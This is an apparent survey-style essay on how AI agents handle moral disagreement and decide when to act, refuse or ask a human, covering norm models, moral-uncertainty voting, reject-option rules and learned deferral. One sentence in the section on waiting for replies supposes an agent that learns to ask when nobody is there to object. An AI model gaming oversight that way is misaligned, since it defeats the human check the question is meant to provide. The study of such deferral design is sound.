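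If everyone in a house thinks the robot shouldn't vacuum now, and the language model gives vacuuming a middling score, GRACE won't ask anybody. A designer who copies this system should also check for model ignorance, for example with an ensemble or the Dirichlet outputs described earlier, before letting the robot act in a "certain" scene.

The explanations did help. The table shows errors and correlations with people's ratings on MannersDB+.

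| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Network using only scene features | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The last two rows leave out ratings that came without a usable explanation. On the whole dataset, GRACE's error was 1.10.

More than half of the improvement came from training on human ratings, which doesn't require asking a person at run time. It would also make sense to apply that correction in scenes where the classifier is certain. The choice of language model hardly mattered. The error with explanations was 1.08 or 1.09 for all five models tested, including a small Llama model whose own scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's.

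The explanations also came from the same people whose ratings the network had to predict. Someone who writes that vacuuming is dangerous with a child nearby has largely revealed their rating. So the experiment shows that a person's reasons help predict that person's view, which is useful for a robot with one owner. But if one parent wants the robot to carry only light things for safety, and the other wants it to carry several heavy ones to save time, GRACE can predict both ratings but has no rule for choosing between them.

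### Looking for the missing fact

Some disagreements disappear once everyone knows the relevant facts, so it makes sense to look for these disagreements first. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to ask about the facts most likely to change a moral verdict. For example, offering a cup of coffee is kind if it's for a colleague but irresponsible if it's for a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

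During training, the model generates a question, and a second model generates two answers, one that supports the usual verdict on the action and one that weakens it. A program merges each answer into the description, and Delphi, the norm model from the first section, outputs a judgment for each version. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two judgments. The same calculation estimated ignorance in an ensemble, where it compared the members' judgments instead of judgments based on two generated answers.

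Suppose the norm model gives a 2% probability of "wrong" if the agent owns the lantern and 90% if a stranger does. Asking "Who owns the lantern?" then yields about 0.69 bits of information. If the probability is 50% whether the lantern is red or green, asking about its color yields none.

Pyatkin and colleagues started from questions that crowdworkers had written, five for each of 6,425 situations. Two or more workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. To test the trained system, annotators tried to think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would reverse it. They thought of both for 44% of the system's questions, compared with 37% for a system that always asked "why" and 34% for the same model without the reward.

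A rival system generated several questions for each situation and picked the one with the greatest divergence. Its imagined answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi. But annotators could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions, so some questions that change a norm model's verdict wouldn't change a person's. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities aren't perfectly calibrated.

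The reward also ignores how likely each answer is. A question can score well because one very unlikely answer would have a large effect, even if the actual answer will almost certainly change nothing. An agent whose questions take up a person's time should weight each possible answer by its probability.

The researchers stopped after three questions because after that the program got worse at merging answers into the description, and the questions became more repetitive and less relevant. They found that the first two questions usually brought out the most important context. A designer could use a similar limit to judge whether people disagree because context is missing or because their values differ. If two or three good answers leave the predicted split near 50–50, the disagreement is probably about values, and more questions are unlikely to help.

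### Choosing what few people object to

If 45% of people object to fully reclining an airline seat but only 10% object to reclining it halfway, the agent can recline halfway. The rule is to choose the action with the lowest predicted share of objectors among those that would achieve the goal. This works well if there is a good compromise and the predictions are accurate.

The language models that Russo and colleagues tested were off by 0.3 or more on the most divided dilemmas, so the gap between predictions of 45% and 10% might reflect a real difference, but the gap between 45% and 30% probably doesn't. Senthilkumar (2024) reports in *Enhancing Language Model Calibration to Human Responses in Ethical Ambiguity via Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on human responses brought language models closer to human judgments, though the much older BERT and RoBERTa still had better cross-entropy scores.

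Counting objectors also treats mild annoyance and serious harm alike. We can see how much this matters in a related method for planning under several moral theories, from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025). It follows a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, in which we imagine each possible outcome and look back on the decision from there. An outcome counts against the chosen action if it violates a moral theory that some outcome of another action doesn't, and if the chosen action was more likely than the other action to violate that theory. For example, a company that tries and fails to develop a life-saving drug has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a risk worth taking. The agent takes the action with the lowest probability of an outcome that counts against it.

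The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. On average, waiting leads to 0.84 deaths and stealing leads to 0.5.

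Suppose these are the only two plans, and a rule against stealing ranks equally with a theory that minimizes deaths. Stealing always breaks the rule, so it has a 100% chance of regret. Waiting is regrettable only if Hal dies, which has an 84% chance. The agent would therefore let Hal wait, even though he would probably die. Kolker and colleagues let the people responsible for the system rank some theories above others, which could reverse this choice. A norm model could do the equivalent by predicting how strongly people object as well as how many do.

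### Following the people affected

The people who bear the consequences often have a better claim to decide than the public does. For example, a household robot can follow its owner's view on vacuuming before breakfast, regardless of how many other people would mind.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine how an assistant might learn such views through conversation. A user, Sally, is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and prefers Malaga because of its lower carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously preferred better-value hotels, which favors Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns which value she puts first and why, which it couldn't have learned from her choice of Malaga alone. Nobody has tested this proposal on users.

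The case is easy because the holiday mostly concerns Sally. On the plane to Malaga, reclining a seat affects both the passenger who wants to do it and the one behind her, and perhaps only one of them is the agent's user. An agent that always followed its user would take that passenger's side.

Following the local community's norm is right for table manners in Delhi, where people mostly agree, but a community can also be as divided as the whole public. The agent also needs a model that has learned the local norms. ClarifyDelphi couldn't provide one, because most of the crowdworkers who supplied its data lived in the United States.

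### Voting between moral views

If nobody has a special claim to decide and no compromise is available, the agent can combine the competing views. Most methods for this come from research on moral uncertainty. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) adopts a philosophical definition of moral uncertainty as uncertainty about evaluative questions, such as whether we should judge actions by how much well-being they produce (utilitarianism) or by whether they follow moral rules (deontology). A norm classifier's uncertainty is instead about a descriptive question, what people would say about an action. A survey can answer that question, but it can't establish which moral theory is correct.

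The mathematics still applies if each view's weight is the share of people who hold it. In Ecoffet and Lehman's method, each theory has a credence, a weight between 0 and 1, which could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. The simplest way to combine theories is to multiply each one's score for an action by its credence and add up the results. But the total depends on the units of the scores. If one theory's scores run to 10 and another's to 100, the second dominates for no good reason, and there may be no common scale for comparing them.

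They therefore want each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, however large the numbers it assigns to actions. In Nash voting, their first method, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, a learner representing each theory spends votes for or against the available actions. The program multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. However, the learners vote tactically, so an action that no theory ranks first can't win, even if it is the best compromise. A theory also gains no extra influence when more is at stake for it.

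Their second method, variance voting, computes the votes directly:

vote for action a = Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total moral value, under theory i, of taking action a in situation s. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, σᵢ² is the variance around that average, averaged over the situations the agent meets, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because the variance is averaged over situations, a theory still has more influence when unusually much is at stake by that theory's standards.

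To see how the methods differ, suppose 60% of people think a passenger may recline her seat because she paid for one that reclines, and 40% think reclining is rude. For simplicity, assume the variance comes only from this decision.

| | Upright | Halfway | Fully reclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| She paid for it (60%) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| It is rude (40%) | 0 | −20 | −100 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | −3.2 | −34 |
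| Variance voting | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum keeps the seat upright because the numbers are bigger in the second view. If the majority's first choice wins, the seat goes all the way back. Variance voting puts it halfway, a compromise that seems right to me only if the bigger numbers don't reflect greater suffering. If the passenger behind really would suffer ten times as much, the weighted sum is the better method.

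A weakness of variance voting is that adding an option no one would choose can change the winner. For example, if a fourth option is slamming the seat back without warning, which the first view scores at 10 and the second at −400, the winner changes from halfway to fully reclined. This happens because the extreme score shrinks the second view's other differences once the scores are normalized. Averaging the variance over many situations would reduce the effect, but it could still matter for an agent whose language model proposes the options, since the model might propose an absurd one.

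No voting method avoids all such problems. Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting method cannot have both of two properties unless a single view determines every result. The first is that adding an option never changes the choice between the others. The second is Pareto efficiency, which rules out choosing an action if every view ranks some alternative above it.

### Five perspectives from one language model

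Ecoffet and Lehman's method needs a numerical score from every theory in every situation. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan get these scores from a language model in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025). They prompt GPT-4o-mini to judge the available actions from the perspectives of consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each perspective, the model assigns a degree of belief to every action.

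The program combines the beliefs with a method engineers use when several sensors report on the same fault. It first measures how far each perspective diverges from the others and gives less weight to those that conflict with the rest. It also adjusts the weights by how spread out each perspective's beliefs are. It then applies Dempster's rule, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. When every belief concerns a single action, the rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result becomes a shaping reward, an extra training reward that steers an agent after it has learned its task. A penalty keeps the agent from moving too far from its original behavior.

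Dempster's rule suits sensors better than moral views. If five perspectives each give one action 0.6 and the other 0.4, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.88 and 0.12. Five independent sensors that lean the same way justify this added confidence about a fault. But five prompts to the same language model aren't independent, and counting a public split 60–40 more than once doesn't make it less divided. Reducing the weight of outliers makes sense for a broken sensor, but with moral views it can keep a minority's view from affecting the result.

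Dubey and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue trapped grandmothers. The combined reward mostly achieved these moral goals better than majority voting, the highest belief or the mean, except for lane changes. On the grid, though, taking the highest belief gave similar results, and a hand-written reward did best. The robot sometimes walked into a sleeping baby even after the language model's output had said this was wrong, because the model reasoned poorly about space.

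These simulations don't test disagreement, since almost everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't wake sleeping babies. The researchers chose the moral goals themselves, and their "human feedback" came from programs that followed set rules. They suggest using judgments by real people as a next step.

### When every view ranks the other action higher

Fixed weights can be unsuitable for a particular situation, and Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should change with context. People usually state their moral preferences about simplified scenarios in which the consequences are known. A robot that can't predict consequences well should perhaps give less weight to a theory that depends on consequences. But changing the weights can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does.

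In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The first theory, act utilitarianism, scores each choice by its consequences. The second follows a rule to save lives where that rule applies, and otherwise scores choices by their consequences too.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
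| Score from the rule-based theory | 4 | 3 |
| Original weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Weights adjusted for context | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Combined score, original weights | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Combined score, adjusted weights | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot has little computing power, so the program multiplies the weight of every score that relies on predicting consequences by 0.1. It then rescales the weights for each room to add up to 1. Both theories rank the left room higher, but with the adjusted weights the robot goes to the room on the right.

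Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, including the standard weighted sum. They don't consider it a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. At Berkeley, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university admitted them at a lower rate overall because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. On this view, a method is misleading if it ignores context.

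The comparison is only partly convincing. Both scores for the left room are unreliable, so rescaling restores their original weights and gives the same total as if both were reliable. The robot's choice changes only because act utilitarianism's 0 for the right room now has less weight. Adding 3 to both of that theory's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the left room then gets 4 and the right room 3, so the robot goes left again. The result therefore depends on where the zero is on a theory's scale, which usually has no moral meaning.

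The same thing could happen to a norm agent that weights groups of people differently for each action, perhaps by counting local opinion more for some actions than others. If the agent instead uses the same weights for every action it compares in a decision, an action that every group ranks below another can't win. Context can still set those weights. If a designer has good reason to vary the weights by action, the program can at least check, before the agent acts, whether there is an alternative that every group prefers.

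## Deciding when to ask a human

A question takes up someone's time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than that time. If the designer can quantify the harm of a wrong action, the loss from a needless refusal and the burden of a question, the agent can use a short calculation to choose between acting, refusing and asking.

### Comparing three costs

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong. If the agent acts, it does harm V with probability p, so its expected loss is p · V. If it refuses, it loses the benefit R whenever the action was acceptable, so its expected loss is (1 − p) · R. Asking a human incurs a loss of q, and we assume for now that the human always answers correctly. The agent chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

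Suppose V is 100, R is 10 and q is 2.

| p | Acting | Refusing | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Act |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |

Asking has a lower expected loss than acting when p is above q/V, which is 0.02. It has a lower expected loss than refusing when p is below 1 − q/R, which is 0.80. So the agent acts when p is below 0.02, refuses when p is above 0.80 and asks in between.

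If the agent had nobody to ask, it would act whenever p was at most R/(V + R), or about 0.09. At that threshold, acting and refusing both have an expected loss of about 9.1, so asking can prevent at most that much loss. If asking itself adds a loss of more than 9.1, the agent should never ask.

This deferral rule comes from the reject option, which Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, analysed in 1970. A classifier with this option can decline to label a case and leave it to someone else, so "rejecting" here means asking a human, not refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which any error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of c, and the classifier rejects when p is between c and 1 − c. The norm agent's limits are not symmetric because its two errors have different penalties. *What are the Differences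 between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to unequal penalties, with a separate threshold for each side.

Chow also described how errors fall as rejections increase. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), rejections reduce errors most effectively at first, and less effectively as the desired error rate falls. In the example, asking about 100 actions with p near 0.02 prevents about two violations. If questions were half as burdensome, the lower limit for asking would drop to 0.01, where 100 questions prevent only about one violation.

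### A human who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the action is wrong or acceptable. Asking now costs

q + 0.05 · p · V + 0.05 · (1 − p) · R = 2.5 + 4.5p

The agent should then ask only when p is between about 0.026 and 0.52. The upper limit falls far because approving a wrong action causes such a large loss. At p = 0.80, the human approves a wrong action in 4% of cases, which adds 4 to the average loss from asking. This brings the total to 6.1, compared with only 2 for refusing.

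If the human is wrong more than about 39% of the time, the agent shouldn't ask at any value of p. This limit matters when people disagree. If 45% of people object to reclining an airline seat, a randomly chosen person contradicts the majority 45% of the time, so an agent that treats the majority view as correct has no reason to ask that person. It may still have good reason to ask the passenger behind, because it can learn from her answer whether reclining this seat would bother her.

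A constant 5% error rate is also too simple, because people probably make more mistakes on the confusing cases that an agent asks about. The designer should measure their error rate on those cases. The question should also include the relevant context, because someone who reads "May I take the lantern?" without learning whose house it is has no better basis for an answer than the norm model had.

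### What the rule assumes about p and the costs

The rule needs a calibrated p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

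The agent only has to know which side of each limit p is on. For example, it refuses whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But the lower limit is hard to check. Among 100 actions with a stated p of 0.02, about two should turn out to be wrong. If the true rate is 0.04, about four will, and 100 actions are too few for a designer to reliably distinguish the two rates.

If the norm model understates p by 0.05 throughout, the agent will take actions whose true p is as high as 0.07. At that p, acting has an expected loss of 7, compared with 2 for asking. Overstating p can make the agent refuse when asking would be better. For example, training on balanced data, as Mujtaba and colleagues did, could produce a score of 0.9 for an action whose true p is about 0.04. An agent that treated this score as p would refuse, with an expected loss of 9.6, instead of asking, with a loss of 2.

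One way to avoid this is to choose both limits without using the probabilities, by trying different pairs on labelled cases and keeping the pair with the lowest total loss. *Abstaining Classification* cites studies in which limits chosen this way beat Chow's rule on real data.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models make this kind of decision sensibly by themselves. In their version, the agent can't refuse and must either implement its own prediction or pass the case to a human, whose judgment counts as correct. If an error costs c_w and a human's time costs c_ℓ, the agent should implement its prediction when the chance that it is right is at least 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. With the costs above, this threshold is 98%. They prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of that chance raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

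The researchers gave eight models from four families several prediction tasks, including whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, and whether crowdworkers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. The toxicity task is close to norm judgment. With each case, the model received the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

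That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so by this estimate they would escalate more than half of cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. None of these values is a mistake, because nobody had told the models how harmful an error would be or how burdensome a question would be. But a designer who lets a language model decide when to ask is adopting that model's threshold, which someone has to measure.

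Without the accuracy figures, the models' behavior implied overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%) because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

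The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose share of correct decisions rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. When it could also reason at length first, the share rose to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning worked best. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B to read off the stated accuracy, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. Its decisions were then almost perfect, even on a task it wasn't trained on. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model used an invented one, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. So the arithmetic is easy to teach, but an ordinary program can do it too, and the hard part is estimating p.

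The harm V and the burden of asking also differ between cases. V should be far higher for an action that might kill someone than for one that might annoy them, and a question is more of a burden at three in the morning than at noon. The rule can handle this if the designer supplies the numbers. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which the penalty for rejection depends on the case.

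### While the agent waits

The rule leaves out the time a human takes to reply. Suppose each minute of delay adds a penalty of 0.5 and the reply takes ten minutes. The total penalty for asking is then 7 instead of 2, and the range in which asking is better than deciding alone shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.30.

While it waits, the agent should do only things that will be acceptable whatever the answer is. It can look for a torch outside, but it shouldn't carry the lantern to the door hoping the human will say yes.

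It also needs a safe way to stop. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots that halt when their uncertainty, averaged over recent steps, exceeds a limit. The limit is a multiple of the robot's average uncertainty in the situations it has already trained on. The robot then gets new demonstrations, retrains and restarts the task. A household robot holding a pan of hot oil can't restart, so its designer has to give it somewhere to put the pan. A robot can also carry on in a more cautious mode, as Flögel and colleagues' social robot did.

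If nobody replies, the agent must either act or refuse, and it minimizes expected loss by acting whenever p is below 0.09. At p = 0.05, it would ask, get no reply and act. A designer may reasonably prefer that the agent treat silence as a no, even though refusing has an expected loss of 9.5 and acting only 5, because the estimate of p may be too low. An agent that learns from reward might also learn to ask when nobody is there to say no.

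Under this rule, the agent takes bigger risks without asking when people often fail to reply. Suppose they answer only half the time and the agent treats silence as a no. Asking then costs 2 + 0.5 · (1 − p) · 10, and the agent asks only when p is between 0.067 and 0.60. It now acts alone on actions up to about three times as risky as before. To prevent this, the designer can forbid the agent to act without approval when p is above 0.02, whatever the reply rate, and give it a second person to contact.

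### Entropy and other triggers

Many systems ask a human whenever a measure of uncertainty passes a limit, without considering the consequences. The most common measure is the entropy of the prediction, which peaks at p = 0.5 regardless of how much is at stake.

Suppose a robot is unsure whether a host would mind which fork it sets out, and thinks there is a small chance that a guest is allergic to the nuts in a dish it is about to serve. The penalty for asking a question is still 2.

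| | Choosing a fork | Serving the nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is wrong | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Harm if wrong (V) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Loss from a needless refusal (R) | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of acting | 0.5 | 100 |
| Average cost of refusing | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Best choice | Decide without asking | Ask |

With an entropy trigger, the robot asks about the fork but serves the nuts without asking. Setting the entropy limit low enough to make it ask about the nuts would also make it ask about every action with p between 0.01 and 0.99, so it would interrupt its owner constantly.

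Entropy is also the same for p and 1 − p, although the losses aren't symmetrical. In the first example, the agent should ask when p is between 0.02 and 0.80. An entropy limit that stops it from asking above 0.80 also stops it from asking below 0.20, where the expected loss from acting can be as high as 20.

The spread of an ensemble's estimates doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members share, and the cost rule doesn't use it directly. If two members output 0.01 and 0.19 for p, the average is 0.10 and the expected cost of acting is 10, the same as if both had output 0.10. A large spread is still a useful warning that the average may be wrong.

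It is better to compare the pessimistic score with the lower limit and the plain average with the upper one, so that more uncertainty leads to more questions. Using the pessimistic score for both limits can make the agent refuse when it should have asked. This happens, for example, if p is 0.75 and the uncertainty adjustment raises it to 0.85, past the upper limit.

Distance from known cases can catch some of the ensemble's shared mistakes, but it also flags harmless actions that are just unusual. Like a prediction set, it doesn't account for what is at stake. All of these signals can help estimate p or show where the estimate is weak, but the decision to ask should still depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of a burden asking would be.

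### Learning where the human does better

So far the human's error rate has been a single number. In learned deferral, the system learns from examples which cases a particular human handles better than the model does. If all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) start from this rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

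To learn this rule, they add one more output to the classifier, meaning "defer". Let s be the softmax outputs, y the correct label and m the human's answer. The training loss for one example is

−log s(y) − 1[m = y] · log s(defer)

This loss always penalizes a low output for the correct label. When the human was right, it also penalizes a low output for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the classifier that minimizes the expected loss follows the ideal rule.

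For example, suppose an action is wrong with probability 0.8 and the human judges such actions correctly 95% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.41 for "wrong", 0.10 for "acceptable" and 0.49 for "defer", so the system asks. If the human is right only 70% of the time, the outputs become 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the system decides for itself. This form of the method has no penalty for asking, so a system whose human is always more accurate than it is would always ask. Mozannar and Sontag say that a penalty for each question is easy to add.

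One alternative is to train a norm model, separately train a second model to predict when the human is right, and ask the human when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag object that the norm model then never adapts to the human's strengths. If the user knows all about table manners in Delhi and nothing about privacy, a small norm model should be trained mainly to get privacy right, and questions about manners should go to her. On artificial data with two groups of cases, where simple linear models were paired with an expert on one group, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training.

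The advantage was smaller on real data. In one experiment the system classified photographs, and the researchers simulated a human by drawing from the answers of 50 crowdworkers per image. Their method reached 96.29% accuracy, and comparing confidence scores reached 95.09%. But their method handed 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for the alternative. It asked about 28 extra questions per 100 images to prevent 1.2 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 23 times as bad as a question. In the example with V = 100 and q = 2, a violation is 50 times as bad as a question, so the extra questions would be worthwhile.

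The experiment closest to norm classification used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The human was again simulated and was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. Learned deferral reached 92.91% accuracy and the confidence comparison 92.42%, a difference too small to matter much. Both beat the classifier alone, which averaged 89.5%.

The researchers measured how much more often acceptable tweets in African-American English were flagged than other acceptable tweets. This gap in false-alarm rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system chose between them by comparing confidence scores, the gap grew to 0.449, perhaps because the system passed many of its doubtful cases in standard English to the human and kept the others. Learned deferral didn't reduce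 the gap significantly. A designer who adds a fair-minded human to a biased norm model should therefore measure the whole system's false alarms for each group.

Learned deferral also requires the human's answers to a large set of training cases. In the photograph experiment, the researchers had these for only some of the images, so they trained a model to predict where the human would err and used it to fill in the rest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on missing expert annotations and on sharing the workload, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where the experts vary. An agent that serves many users would need to handle all three problems.

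### Setting an error budget instead of prices

Some designers can't put a number on how bad a violation is, but can set an error budget, the share of autonomous actions that they will allow to be wrong. An agent can stay within this budget on average and still make bad decisions. Suppose it faces 900 actions with a probability p = 0.01 of being wrong and 100 with p = 0.30. If it takes all of them, about 39 are wrong, which is within a budget of 5%. But if each violation counts as a loss of V = 100, the expected loss on the 100 risky actions is 3,000 if the agent takes them and 200 if it asks about them. An error budget therefore works best as an upper limit, with a stricter rule for any single action that could do serious harm.

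*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to keep to such a budget. Its system compares two chatbot responses and predicts which one most people prefer, but gives a judgment only when its confidence is at least λ. To set λ, the system uses about 500 cases that people have already labelled, starting with a very strict value and lowering it step by step. At each step it counts the judgments that pass and the errors among them, and uses these counts to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. It keeps the last λ before the bound exceeds the budget.

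Suppose the error budget is 10%, and the designer wants 90% confidence of staying within it. If 100 judgments pass and five are wrong, the upper bound is about 9.1%, so the program can continue. With six errors, the bound is just over 10%, and the program has to stop. Unlike a conformal threshold, this method controls the share of errors among the judgments the system actually makes, which an error budget requires.

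Jung and colleagues compute the confidence using what they call simulated annotators. The program prompts the language model five times, each time with five examples of one person's past preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the error still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement there came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating people.

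To save money, the system starts with a small model, Mistral-7B. If Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the system gives no judgment.

| | Reddit summaries | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Cases judged | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
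| Judgments made by GPT-4 | 43.5% | 17.5% |

The runs are 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases, and the method was supposed to meet the target in at least 90% of them. With GPT-4 as the only judge, relying on the observed error rate instead of the upper bound met the target in 47.5% of runs on summaries and 54.4% on conversations. Treating GPT-4's confidence as its actual chance of being right did worse, meeting the target on conversations in only 0.1% of runs.

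No human took part in the test, but in a real deployment someone would have to handle the 44% of summaries or 37% of conversations that the system left undecided. People disagree about many of these cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five opinions on each conversation in a sample. On average, 90.2% of people shared the majority's view on the conversations the system judged, compared with 81.5% on those it left undecided. So for some of the undecided cases, asking one human would only add another opinion.

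The system judged preferences between responses, not norms. The method should also work for norms, because it uses the majority view of a group of people as its reference, as many norm models do. It still worked when calibration and test cases came from different chatbots. But the test didn't include an agent that picks the most rewarding of the actions that pass.

### A separate bound for each case

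A single threshold controls only the average error. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (June 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues try to estimate reliability for each case separately.

Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After every round, the program summarises the debate in two numbers, which are the support for the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the k past debates with the most similar numbers and checks how often the leading answer was right. This gives a cautious estimate of the system's reliability:

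L = (share of the k past cases that were right) − b − √(ln 400 / 2k)

The term b allows for differences between the past cases and the new one. The last term allows for chance and shrinks as k grows. The program tries k = 128, 256 and 512 and keeps the highest L. If L is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and if L is still too low after four rounds, the system defers to a human.

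The error budget β limits how often the system acts and is wrong, as a share of all cases, including those it defers. In the main experiments, the researchers subtracted 0.03 from β to allow for bad luck in the calibration data and 0.02 for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. The remaining β − 0.05 is the risk the system may take when it acts, so L must be at least 1.05 − β.

With a budget of 0.10, the system can act only if L reaches 0.95. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and b were zero, L would be only about 0.923, so the system can't act at this budget. It would need about 1,200 neighbours, all of them right. In the experiments, it deferred every case at β = 0.10.

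Wang and colleagues therefore used much larger budgets for their main results, with a different one for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Errors if it always answers | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 12% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 11% |
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 9% |
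| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 12% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 4% |

The paper's highlighted result, that the method used only 9–12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks, is less impressive than it sounds. Every budget is larger than the error rate of a system that answers everything, so the method could have stayed within budget without deferring at all. The researchers also used training data to choose each budget, picking the one that allowed the most action while no more than 10% of it was used, so the procedure was designed to produce a result close to 10%. They acknowledge that no one should deploy the method with the GPQA and MuSR budgets.

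Fixed budgets better show how the method would behave in use. At β = 0.15, it acted on 74.9% of BBH questions and 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, and was correct about 98% of the time on both. It deferred everything on the other four benchmarks. This was too cautious on ARC, where answering every question would have produced about 5% errors, a third of the budget. At β = 0.30, it also acted on some ARC and LogiQA questions, but still deferred all of GPQA and MuSR, which have few calibration cases and high error rates.

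The method needs a lot of labelled data. On MMLU-Pro at β = 0.15, cutting the stored cases from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions it acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%. Describing each debate in more detail, by adding the runner-up's support and the entropy to the two original numbers, also reduced the share, from 29.8% to 26.5%, because similar past cases became harder to find.

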